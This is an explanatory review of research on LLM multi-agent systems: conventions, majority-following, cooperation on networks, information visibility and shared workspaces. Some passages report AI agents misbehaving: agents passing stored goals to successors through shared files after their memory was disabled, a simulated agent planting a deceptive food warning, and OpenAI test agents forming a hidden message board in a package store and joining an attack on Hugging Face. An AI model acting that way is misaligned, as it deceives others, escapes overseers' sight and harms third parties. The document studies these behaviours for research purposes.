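Groups settled on some letters more often than others, although all the letters were equally good. When the list included the letter A, groups always settled on it because individual agents overwhelmingly picked A on their first turn. But some groups favoured certain letters even though their members had shown no significant preference on the first turn.

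To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, and recorded how a Llama 3.1 agent responded to different histories. With no history, it chose M 51% of the time. After one interaction, it nearly always kept its letter if the pair had matched and switched if they had not.

With two letters, this habit alone can never produce a convention. If an agent that plays Q meets one that plays M, both fail and both switch, so the group still has as many Qs and Ms as before. The shares can change only when agents depart from the habit, and by the third interaction this model's departures favoured M:

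| First interaction (own letter, partner's letter) | Second interaction | Letter the habit gives | How often the agent chose the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, M | M, Q | Q | 55% |
| M, Q | Q, M | M | 15% |
| M, M | M, Q | Q | 16% |
| Q, Q | Q, M | M | 6% |

The first two histories are mirror images, as are the last two, so an agent that treated the letters alike would depart equally often in both rows of a pair. The actual agent departed much more often when that meant playing M. Averaged over the likely histories, it chose M 56% of the time in its third interaction. Agents then met M more often in successful interactions, which strengthened the preference.

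Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can have a bias that its members lack in isolation. This is true of the members' first choices. But the percentages in the table come from single agents responding to written histories, so each agent was already biased in how it reacted to experience. Asking an agent for a letter before it has any history won't reveal this bias.

### Why large groups always pick the same word

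*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by members of the same research team. They used eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his". With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. For each memory, the researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word, and then used these probabilities to simulate large groups.

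In groups of 24 agents, interaction sometimes amplified a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created a preference or reversed one. When choosing between "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical tendencies on the first turn, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his". The pairing rule, rewards and memory length were the same for all four models.

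Larger groups agreed on the favoured word more often. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between "White" and "African", they agreed on "African" in 60% of groups of 3, 72% of groups of 10, 98% of groups of 100 and practically all groups of 1,000.

Flint and colleagues explain this with an equation for a group so large that chance evens out. Let x_k be the share of agents that currently have memory k. Then

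dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term represents agents that replace memory k with a new one when they play. In the second term, x_i x_j is the chance that an agent with memory i meets one with memory j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that this meeting leaves the first agent with memory k. The equation is deterministic, so groups that start from the same state always end the same way.

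Full agreement on either word is a fixed point, a state that the equation leaves unchanged. The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of all states from which the group moves towards that point. Similarly, raindrops that land close together but on opposite sides of a mountain ridge flow into different valleys.

Every group starts with empty memories, and therefore in the same state. In a small group, a few chance matches can lead the agents to settle on a different word than they otherwise would. If agents make their first choices by tossing a coin, a word's share typically differs from one half by about 16 percentage points in a group of 10, 5 points in a group of 100 and half a point in a group of 10,000. Beyond a certain size, these deviations are too small to change the outcome, so adding more agents no longer affects which word wins.

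The group size at which groups start always picking the same word depends on how far the starting point is from the boundary between the two outcomes, which varies with the model and the words. Llama groups choosing between "short" and "tall" always picked the same word at sizes from two agents up, while Qwen groups choosing between "Black" and "White" still varied at sizes up to about 10,000. Sometimes agreement on the weaker word is unstable, so only agreement on the stronger word can last. For Llama, agreement on either "less" or "more" is unstable, and large groups never settled.

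Tests on small groups can therefore be misleading. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more lean towards "gay". A developer who tested only groups of up to five would predict the wrong word for all larger ones. Flint and colleagues also let agents give short reasons for their choices, and the preference again grew with group size. However, each group consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other.

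### Committed minorities

A committed minority of agents can overturn an established convention by always using a different word, whatever happens to them. The other agents mostly keep the old word until the minority reaches a critical size, and then the whole group switches to the new one. In experiments with people, the critical size was about 25% of the group.

For language models, Flint Ashery and colleagues found critical sizes ranging from 2% (one agent in a group of 48 Llama 3 agents) to 67% (16 agents in a group of 24 Llama 2 agents, which is no longer a minority). Groups took more committed agents to overturn if they had settled on the stronger of two words, the one that usually wins when a group starts without a convention. Llama 3.1 groups that began with the weaker word abandoned it without any committed agents.

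The two extremes are not fully comparable because Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five, and for the other models the researchers counted only changes that happened within 30 rounds. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the critical share also depends on group size, approaching the value predicted for an infinitely large group as the number of agents grows.

### Following the majority without a reward

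Agents in the naming game earn points when their choices match. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia removed that incentive in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in Science Advances in August 2026), and tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. At the start, half the agents in a group support one meaningless option, such as the letter k, and half support another. A program then picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of what all the others support, and asks which option it wants to support. The agents have no memory, exchange no arguments, and receive no reward and no instruction to agree.

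In groups of 50, each agent chose about ten times. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached it in none.

Let m be an option's lead, meaning its share of the group minus the other option's share. If 60% of the agents support it, m is 0.2. De Marzo and colleagues found that the chance that an agent chooses this option is approximately

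P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. They call β the majority force. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it joins the majority. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which atoms tend to line up with one another.

| Majority force β | Chance of choosing an option with 60% support | Chance of choosing an option with 80% support | Share on which a very large group settles |
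|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 65% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 77% | 50% |
| 2 | 69% | 92% | 98% |
| 3 | 77% | 97% | 99.7% |

At β = 0.5, an option with 60% support attracts 55% of new choices, so its lead shrinks. At β = 2, it attracts 69%, so its lead grows. The threshold is β = 1, where an option with a small lead attracts almost exactly its own share of new choices.

Unanimity requires a stronger pull. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, which is less than one only if β is greater than half the natural logarithm of N. De Marzo and colleagues use this threshold. A group of 50 needs a β of about 2, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5. Even large groups agree quickly above the threshold, but the expected time to unanimity grows exponentially with group size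 below it.

For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so at some size it drops below the rising threshold. This happened at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo describes the formula as a law that every tested model obeys. The preprint's claim is more limited, because GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the formula and leaned slightly against small majorities.

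### Is there still a limit for newer models?

Larger groups agreed less easily in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, but became more predictable in the naming game. An important difference is how much each agent has to read. An agent in the naming game sees its last five interactions regardless of group size, while an agent in the other experiment sees a list that grows with every additional agent.

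In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) tested whether the long list causes the limit. He put the experiment's question to six models. When he added the number of supporters of each option to GPT-4o's prompt, its majority force stopped falling with group size. GPT-4o also had no more difficulty with longer lists when he asked only which option was more common, and De Marzo and colleagues had likewise found little difference between models in simple counting. GPT-4o can apparently identify the majority, but does so less reliably when asked which option to support.

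The models in the original study are now more than two years old. Of the newer ones that Itkin tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even narrow majorities at every size, so he found no size limit for them. He also lists DeepSeek as having no limit, because its β stayed at about 1.9 however long the list was. But he requires only that β be above 1, which is enough for a lasting majority. Unanimity is a stricter test, and a β of 1.9 is enough for it only in groups of up to about 45 agents. His limits for older models, such as about 900 for GPT-4o, also use the looser test, so they aren't comparable with the earlier limits. His study is a preprint by a single author, and nobody appears to have repeated it yet.

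### Why the agents still matter

Nobody had given the agents in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment the objective of agreeing, so their pull towards the majority is a disposition. The group's agreement depends on the agents as well as on the structure of their interaction. In groups of 50 with the same prompt, opinions and order of play, GPT-4 Turbo agents always reached unanimity and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. Agents that prefer to do the opposite of the majority, like some of those in the El Farol experiments, would keep the group divided.

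A disposition can also work against an agent's task. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a preprint in which Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia asked models simple visual questions, such as which of two lines was as long as a third. The models always answered correctly when alone. When the prompt stated that a group had chosen the wrong line, they began to choose it too, more often if the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges" than of "kids" or "chatbots". The models had no need to defer to experts, as someone unsure of the answer might.

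In the naming game, the convention depends on both the agents' objectives and their dispositions. The reward gives each agent a reason to match its partner, and so to use the most common letter. It gives no reason to favour M over Q after histories that are identical except that the two letters are swapped. That preference comes from the model, and a different model may favour Q.

De Marzo told Dolan that adding goals or rewards should make coordination easier. This is plausible if agents are rewarded for matching, as in the naming game. But in the El Farol bar problem, agents do better when they choose differently from most of the others, so rewarding them for that would work against the majority force.

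*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explanation is incomplete if it names the initial structure and the final pattern but not the process that connects them. For majority-following, β describes much of that process, and researchers can measure it by asking single agents to respond to lists of opinions. But even the structure and the agents' habits together may not determine which convention a group has. In another preprint that Dolan describes, De Marzo and colleagues added a few stubborn agents to a simulated group, and the rest came to share their opinion. The others kept that opinion after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. A group with the same model and rules but without that history could have held the opposite opinion.

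## Who interacts with whom and who observes whom

An agent can follow a majority only if it can see what the others are doing. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, every agent saw everyone's opinion. In many groups, though, an agent sees only some of the others, and the ones it sees may not be the ones whose actions affect it.

If ten assistants share one rate-limited service, the interaction network links them all. If the operator starts showing all ten a log of each assistant's requests, the information network goes from empty to complete, but the interaction network stays the same. If the operator then moves five assistants to a second server, the interaction network splits into two groups of five, while the log still shows all ten.

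Most research on cooperation in networks does not separate the two, because the players see exactly the neighbours they play with.

### Why clusters of cooperators can survive

Evolutionary game theorists study how strategies spread when successful players gain offspring or imitators. In their simplest dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour to receive a larger benefit b. A defector pays nothing but still receives benefits from cooperating neighbours. If everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, defectors earn more than cooperators, and selection works against cooperation.

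On a sparser graph, cooperators can survive in clusters because much of what they give goes to other cooperators. This effect is called network reciprocity. Ohtsuki and Nowak describe it as a generalisation of earlier work on players arranged in space.

A ring is the easiest case. Let b be 5 and c be 1, and suppose a block of cooperators borders a block of defectors. A cooperator inside its block loses 2 and receives 10, so it earns 8. The cooperator at the border earns 3, the defector next to it earns 5, and defectors further away earn nothing. When a random player dies, its two neighbours compete to fill the empty place, and the one that earned more has better odds. If the border defector dies, the border cooperator (3) competes with a defector from further away (0). If the border cooperator dies, a cooperator from inside the block (8) competes with the border defector (5). In both cases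 the cooperator has earned 3 more than its competitor, so the block of cooperators tends to grow, even though the border defector earns more than the cooperator next to it.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, extended this reasoning to graphs where each player has k neighbours. When a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour, which is worth b, but cooperating with all k of its neighbours costs it ck. The cooperator therefore has the higher payoff if b − ck > 0, or b/c > k. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, selection favours cooperation if players have 4 neighbours (5 − 4 = 1) but not 8 (5 − 8 = −3).

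The rule depends on how strategies spread. Under death–birth updating, the process just described, the threshold is k. Under imitation, a random player either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, and is more likely to choose a strategy that earned more. This raises the threshold to k + 2. Under birth–death updating, a successful player reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The two players at the border then compete directly, and the defector has the advantage.

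| How strategies spread | Cooperation needs | b/c = 5, 4 neighbours | b/c = 5, 8 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | b/c > k | Favoured | Not favoured |
| Imitation | b/c > k + 2 | Not favoured | Not favoured |
| Birth–death | No ratio is enough | Not favoured | Not favoured |

The derivation also assumes weak selection, meaning that the game has only a small effect on who reproduces (fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, with w close to zero). The population must be much larger than k, and players must always cooperate or always defect. In a population of 100, "favoured" means only that a single cooperator among 99 defectors has a better than 1% chance of eventually taking over, which is the chance it would have if its strategy made no difference. In simulations with 100 and 500 players, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that exceeding the threshold was necessary but not always sufficient.

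Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) allowed links of different strengths and replaced k with an "effective degree". By this measure, a player with many weak links and a few strong ones counts as having few neighbours.

Separating the two networks makes cooperation harder. *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco, 2007) gives each player h partners in the game and g role models who can take its place, and l players are in both groups. Selection then favours cooperation only if b/c > hg/l. If a player's four partners are also its four role models, the threshold is 4, as before. If only three of the partners are also among the four role models, the threshold is 16/3, or about 5.3, so a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 is no longer enough.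 With no overlap, selection never favours cooperation in this game.

### Dilemmas on networks, with people and with language models

Experiments with people have given network reciprocity only limited support. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people play a public goods game on five graphs, ranging from separate cliques to a random graph. They found that the choice of graph had no significant effect on average contributions. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) noted that people on lattices cooperate substantially less than the models predict.

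In some experiments, the benefit of cooperating may have been too small for a fixed network to help. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017) simulated players that each had two neighbours and learned from their own payoffs. When the ratio of benefit to cost (b/c) was 6, players cooperated more if they kept the same neighbours than if the network was reshuffled. When it was 2, reshuffling made no such difference. Both results agree with experiments on people and with the rule that a fixed network favours cooperation only when b/c exceeds the number of neighbours.

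Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Two cooperators earn 7 each, a defector earns 10 from a cooperator, who gets nothing, and two defectors get nothing. The researchers called the actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game. One network was a lattice of 625 agents with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 agents with 2 to 16 neighbours each. Theorists had expected the network with varying numbers of neighbours to promote cooperation.

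| Share of choices that were cooperative | Lattice | Uneven network |
|---|---|---|
| People, fixed neighbours | 37% | 41% |
| People, neighbours reshuffled every round | 29% | 32% |
| Llama 4, fixed neighbours | 29% | 31% |
| Llama 4, neighbours reshuffled every round | 24% | 36% |

When neighbours were fixed, the shape of the network made little difference to how much either people or Llama 4 cooperated. People cooperated about eight percentage points more with fixed neighbours than with changing ones. Llama 4 cooperated more with fixed neighbours only on the lattice, and cooperated less with them on the uneven network.

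The choice of model mattered more. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 because, of the nine models they tried on the lattice, it came closest to the human average. The others settled at markedly different levels under the same payoffs. Even Llama 4 agents were more alike than people were, and they reacted differently to their neighbours' last moves. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), Mistral agents in mixed groups cooperated at least 94% of the time on each of three kinds of network, while Phi3 agents never exceeded 37%. The network still mattered for Gemma3 agents, which cooperated 44% of the time on a small-world graph and 81% on a random one.

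*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) shows a clearer effect of the graph. In this study, 50 copies of a small Llama model played with prompts that gave them different personality types. On a regular graph, where every agent had four neighbours, both sides cooperated on 48% of links, compared with 37% on a small-world graph with many long shortcuts. Qiu argues that shortcuts let defectors reach distant clusters of cooperators, which are safer on a highly clustered graph. But clustering cannot explain why the regular graph had the most cooperation, because that graph was the least clustered of those tested. Only 9% of its possible triangles among neighbours were closed, compared with 34% on the small-world graph with few shortcuts, where cooperation was slightly lower.

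The personalities of the most central agents had a larger effect. Qiu changed only the personalities of the five best-connected agents on a scale-free graph. Mutual cooperation was 68% when all five had a sociable, caring personality and 28% when they had a commanding, goal-oriented one. Some of this difference comes directly from the five agents' own games, since well-connected agents play more of the games.

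### When seeing more leaves a group worse off

A single decision-maker cannot lose by receiving free information, because it can ignore the information. But in a game, other players also receive the information and may respond in ways that hurt everyone. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) traces this point to the economist Jack Hirshleifer's writing in the 1970s and a well-known version published in 2002 by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin.

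Insurance is a simple example. Two farmers each have a harvest worth 100, and they know that a flood will destroy one of the harvests, but not which one. They can agree to split the surviving harvest, so that each is sure of 50. If, before they sign, a public forecast shows which field will flood, the owner of the safe field will refuse, and one farmer will end up with 100 and the other with nothing. If both prefer a sure 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing, both would vote beforehand to keep the forecast secret.

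In Morris and Shin's model, which is closer to a group of agents, each player wants to estimate something accurately and stay close to the others' estimates. A published figure helps with both, so the players rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, and any error in it shifts all their estimates in the same direction. If they already have good private information, making the published figure more accurate can lower welfare.

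Ilami and Heydari tested how visibility affects language-model agents by changing only the information network. Ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B all played in the same game for 20 rounds, so the interaction network was always complete. Every agent knew its own history and received an anonymous summary of the last round, such as the number of agents at the bar. The researchers then added as many as 90 one-way links, each letting one agent see another's past actions. The links never revealed payoffs or current choices, and the agents could not send messages.

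The study comprises 1,080 episodes, each a complete 20-round game, with 12 episodes for every combination of game and information network. In three of the six games, the action that attracts an individual agent broadly suits the group:

- In the **bandit** game, an agent takes a safe reward of 10 or pays 8 to try an option that is secretly worth 24. One agent's discovery is useful to all who see it.
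- In **sum guessing**, the agents pick numbers that should add up to a hidden target. Welfare is the distance from the target, counted as a negative number.
- In the **stag hunt**, an agent takes 12 for certain or tries for 20, which it gets only if all ten agents do the same.

In the other three, private and collective interests conflict:

- In the **public-goods** game, each agent has 20 tokens a round. A contributed token returns 0.5 to its owner and 5 to the group as a whole.
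- In the **threshold** version, contributions pay nothing until they total 800 over the whole game. After that, the group receives 400 in every remaining round.
- In **El Farol**, the bar is worth 10 to each visitor if at most six agents come and −2 if more do, while staying at home is worth 1.

The table shows average welfare, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. The last column is a rank correlation, which would be +1 if welfare rose with every increase in the number of links and −1 if it always fell.

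| Game | No links | All 90 links | Correlation with number of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 1,823 | 2,031 | +0.89 |
| Sum guessing | −8,640 | −5,665 | +0.35 |
| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 | +0.06 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
| Threshold public goods | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
| El Farol | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

Letting agents observe one another helped in the bandit game and sum guessing, made no clear difference in the stag hunt, and lowered welfare in the other three games. In the public-goods game, welfare was highest with no links, when agents saw only the group total. The payoffs imply that agents then contributed about 13 of their 20 tokens on average, compared with about 6 when they saw everyone's contributions. In the threshold game, the group earned little more under full visibility than the 2,566 it would have earned by never contributing.

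Welfare did not always decline steadily as links were added. In the threshold game, it fell until there were 40 links, nearly recovered at 70 and then dropped to its lowest point at 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that seeing others spreads free-riding but also helps agents reach the threshold together. In the El Farol game, 25 links did not reduce welfare (196, compared with 192 for no links), but the group did badly at every level of visibility. It would have earned about 820 if six agents had visited every round, and with all 90 links it earned slightly less than if everyone had always stayed at home.

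Ilami and Heydari attribute the pattern to coupling, meaning that agents adjust to the peers they see, much as in DeGroot's averaging model. Visibility therefore spreads whatever most of the group is already doing, which helps if that behaviour is good for the group and hurts if it is free-riding. The researchers checked the logs for this adjustment. In the public-goods game, when the peers an agent could see had given one token less on average, its next contribution was about 0.38 tokens lower, controlling for its own last contribution and those of the agents it couldn't see. In the El Farol game, by contrast, agents became less likely to go if the peers they saw had gone. If many agents react this way to the same crowd, they all stay at home the next time.

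The evidence that visibility changed behaviour in this group is strong, because nothing else varied within each game. The evidence for the general rule about aligned and conflicting interests is weaker, because it comes from six games. If the games' correlations were ordered at random, the three aligned games would take the top three places one time in twenty. The researchers had also adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs so that information could make a difference, and in the El Farol prompt they told agents that going to the bar was "usually the better choice", which encourages crowding.

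### Two clusters joined by a bridge

A designer who lets agents see some of the others also has to decide which ones. Ilami and Heydari compared four information networks, each with 40 one-way links. In the hub graph, a few agents have many more links than the rest, while in the regular graph all agents have the same number. The expander has no separate communities, and the barbell has two tight clusters joined by a bridge.

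The choice hardly mattered in the three aligned games. The table shows the other three games, along with the no-links results from the earlier comparison.

| Information network | Public goods | Threshold public goods | El Farol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 9,299 | 3,628 | 192 |
| Hub | 8,870 | 3,567 | 163 |
| Regular | 8,761 | 3,135 | 124 |
| Expander | 8,032 | 3,425 | 151 |
| Barbell | 6,189 | 3,110 | 110 |

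The barbell had the lowest average welfare in all three games, 13% to 33% below the hub. Every arrangement of the 40 links did worse than having no links.

In evolutionary models, tight clusters protect cooperation, an effect called network reciprocity, because successful strategies replace unsuccessful ones. Ilami and Heydari argue that this does not apply to their agents, which only adjust to what they see. Each cluster therefore reinforces its own bad habits, and a single bridge between clusters carries too little outside information to correct them.

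Clusters gave no protection for a simpler reason too. All ten agents paid into the same pool and drew equal shares, so contributors in one cluster helped free-riders in the other as much as they helped each other. An agent that kept all its tokens earned 20 more per round than one that gave them all, wherever the two stood in the information network. In the formula of Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco, the arrangement of role models also makes no difference if everybody plays with everybody. All of a player's role models are then also its partners, so l equals g and the threshold hg/l is just h. The formula assumes a population much larger than h, so it is not exact for ten agents. The barbell result therefore does not contradict network reciprocity, which requires clusters in the interaction network.

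The researchers' account of the bridge also has problems. Every agent received the anonymous summary in every round, so neither cluster lacked information about the whole group. Nor does a lack of mixing explain the results for the regular graph, which had the largest spectral gap of the four, at 0.44. The barbell had by far the smallest, at 0.07, yet the two graphs' results in the threshold game and at El Farol were too close to tell apart reliably. The barbell was clearly worse than all the others only in the public-goods game.

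Four graphs are too few to show which property causes the harm. The barbell has the most separate communities, the most closed triangles and the slowest mixing, and Ilami and Heydari decline to single out any of these. They also acknowledge that they tested only one model and one congestion game. A more capable model might imitate less, or work out what the links reveal from the anonymous summary alone.

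### Transparency as a design choice

Ilami and Heydari advise operators to ask what behaviour visibility will amplify before deciding how much to reveal, which they cannot tell from the payoffs alone. When Qiu removed information about neighbours' behaviour from the prompts, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from about 45% to 25%. If agents copy what they see, visibility can spread cooperation as well as free-riding. But Qiu's agents also used a different model, had assigned personalities and played a separate game with each neighbour, and any of these might explain the difference. An operator would have to test several levels of visibility with the agents it plans to use.

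Agents can also use information about others to punish them or choose partners, not just to copy them. In Ostrom's cases, monitoring went together with sanctions. Qwen agents in the public-goods game could see a free-rider but could not fine, exclude or even criticise it, so they could respond only by changing their own contributions. Adding sanctions might reverse the effect of visibility, though the earlier experiments suggest that agents are often reluctant to punish. Where players can choose their partners, knowing who has cooperated lets them avoid defectors, but *Know Thy Neighbor* (2014) reports that such information can hurt cooperation if players have to pay for it.

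Designers can choose what information agents see as well as which agents see it. In these experiments, agents with "no links" still saw a public total after every round. The results therefore support publishing totals without individual records in some settings, but they do not support secrecy in general.

An operator can show each agent only the group total while keeping a full log for its staff and auditors, so none of this is a reason to hide agents' actions from the people responsible for them. Those people are then outside the agents' information network, and what they see cannot set off imitation unless they act on it.

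## Shared tools, workspaces and underlying models

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which agents could message or see one another. Agents can also become linked through resources that their designers provided only for work, such as a folder, database, code repository or tool. If one agent can write somewhere that another reads, information can pass between them even if neither can send messages.

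### How a note changes another agent's plan

Suppose several coding agents work on the same repository, one after another, and have no messaging tool.

1. Agent A tries to upgrade a software library and finds that the new version breaks the login page. It undoes the change and leaves a comment in the file that lists the libraries: "Keep version 3, version 4 breaks login."
2. A finishes its task and shuts down.
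3. The next day, agent B starts on a request to upgrade every library. It opens the file, so A's comment becomes part of B's prompt, next to the code.
4. B drops this library from its plan and upgrades the rest. It also copies the comment into the project's general notes, where agents that never open the file will read it.

A never addressed B, and the two never ran at the same time. The comment changed B's plan partly because of structure, since the harness put it in B's prompt, and partly because of disposition, since B's model tends to treat statements in code files as true. An agent that tested version 4 itself might have found that someone had since fixed the login page.

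Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in the surroundings. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites build a nest without directing one another. Each termite responds to the state of the nest, and its work changes the nest that the next termite responds to. Traces written in ordinary language can also contain reasons, plans and lies.

A folder that n agents can read and write can add as many as n(n − 1) one-way links to the information network, even if a diagram of the message channels shows none. For ten agents, that is up to 90 links, as many as in the full-visibility games of Ilami and Heydari. To find such links, a designer has to list what each agent can write to and what each can read, then look for overlaps.

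Disabling agents' memory interface may not stop them from passing goals to later agents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents stored goals from their own prompts for later agents to pursue, including agents that ran a different model. When the memory interface was disabled, some of them passed the goals on through shared files instead. This complicates the agent swap described at the start, because replacement agents may take over their predecessors' objectives if the workspace stays in place. A clean test therefore requires clearing the workspace too.

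### A world where the notes outlast their authors

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, studies such traces in a simulated world. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid and need food to survive. They can reproduce, give or steal energy, and broadcast messages to agents nearby. They can also create artefacts, which are named pieces of text that stay on a square until they expire or an agent moves or destroys them. An agent that enters the square gets the text in its prompt and can edit the artefact. Agents live for at most 100 time steps, but a run can last 3,000, so an artefact can affect agents born many generations after its author died.

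In one run, an agent left a "command beacon" at step 2603 that ordered everyone to report to a certain square. Other agents responded with a series of manifestos for independence, the last at step 2707. The agent that wrote the beacon must have died by then, so the others were disputing a text it had left behind. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) quotes more practical artefacts, such as notes that recorded paths across the grid and a hub for sharing energy when food was scarce.

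To test what the readable notes contributed, the researchers ran a version in which agents could still create artefacts and talk to their neighbours but could not perceive the artefacts.

| | Artefacts readable | Artefacts not readable |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a run, in steps | 1,671 | 2,251 |
| Artefacts created per agent | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Complexity score of the artefacts | 0.68 | 0.60 |

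Without readable artefacts, the population split into more communities than in any other condition, 16.6 on average, and these had the least collective memory and division of labour. Acts of aggression were also more frequent. Readable artefacts thus helped agents organise, but populations without them survived longer. The researchers suggest this may be because the agents had less to process. Each condition had only five runs, and Claude models rather than people labelled most of the behaviour.

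On average, 41% of the agents in an artefact's own community read it, compared with 6% of agents outside it. The researchers take this as evidence that groups develop a shared memory. But part of the gap follows from how they identified the communities, because they counted both exchanging artefacts and meeting as ties between agents.

Agents can also use artefacts to mislead each other. One agent created a note called FoodWarning1, which described the south as short of food. According to its own reasoning, the agent wanted to keep others away so that it could collect the food there. Agents can therefore use notes in a shared workspace to influence competitors as well as teammates.

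### What goes wrong in a shared workspace

Conflicting writes can destroy work even when no agent makes a mistake. Suppose a shared file records 10 spare parts in stock. Agents A and B both read the file. A uses three parts and writes 7, then B uses two and writes 8. The correct count is 5, but B's write has erased A's update. The usual remedy is to number each version of the file and have the system reject any write based on an old version. B's write would then fail, and B would have to read the file again before subtracting its two parts. Prompting agents to check for other users before writing gives weaker protection, because another agent may write between the check and the update.

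An agent can make mistakes when it acts on a copy of data after the original has changed. If a record changes at random moments, once an hour on average, a copy that is 15 minutes old is out of date about 22% of the time. Notes about the world can also go stale, as when an artefact in the simulated world still reads "Food is at (6,6)" after somebody has eaten the food. Agents there can set an expiry date when they create an artefact, which limits the damage if they choose the date well.

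When many agents read the same stored entry, an error in it affects all of them at once. Suppose 100 agents need the same figure each day, and each lookup has a 1% chance of going wrong. If every agent looks it up separately, an average of one agent a day has a wrong figure. If one agent looks it up and the others copy it from shared memory, all 100 have a wrong figure on about one day in 100, and none do on the other days. The average number of errors is the same, but when the shared figure is wrong, no agent has a correct one and can flag the error. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that corrupt entries can spread through a shared store faster than checks on individual agents can contain them, because every agent trusts the store.

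Shared memory can also expose true information to people who should not see it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group's agent that saves one member's preferred methods for crystallography experiments in a shared playbook. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the member's unpublished plans. *Always-On Agents* proposes that writing something to shared memory must never silently expand who may read it. In MemLeak, a 2026 study that *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* summarises, searches of a pooled memory returned other users' entries. Three fixes each prevented this in tests with synthetic users: dividing the store by user, filtering entries by owner, and checking ownership before the agent saw the results.

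A shared tool that fails can stop every agent that needs it. If 20 agents each have their own copy of a tool, and each copy is independently down 1% of the time, at least one agent is idle 18% of the time, but all 20 are almost never idle at once. If they share one copy, all 20 are idle 1% of the time. Agents that keep resending failed requests can prolong the outage. Feng and colleagues count isolating failures, reconciling simultaneous updates and recording where information came from among the main tasks in running a system of agents.

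### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face mentioned earlier grew out of an unplanned message board that connected agents at OpenAI on a much larger scale. In July 2026, the company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, but they could all fetch software packages from a shared store.

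According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the practice began two months earlier, in training. On 12 May an agent needed a database file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. This required only the ordinary access OpenAI had given them for fetching packages.

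On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents made the store unavailable. OpenAI replaced it two days later, which erased the old messages, but by 8 July agents had begun leaving messages in the new store. The replacement still gave them a shared channel. They may also have kept a habit of leaving messages, as OpenAI notes that it had trained these agents while the earlier board existed.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. The main board began when one agent asked for ideas about a task it could not solve. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent one another over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the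 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

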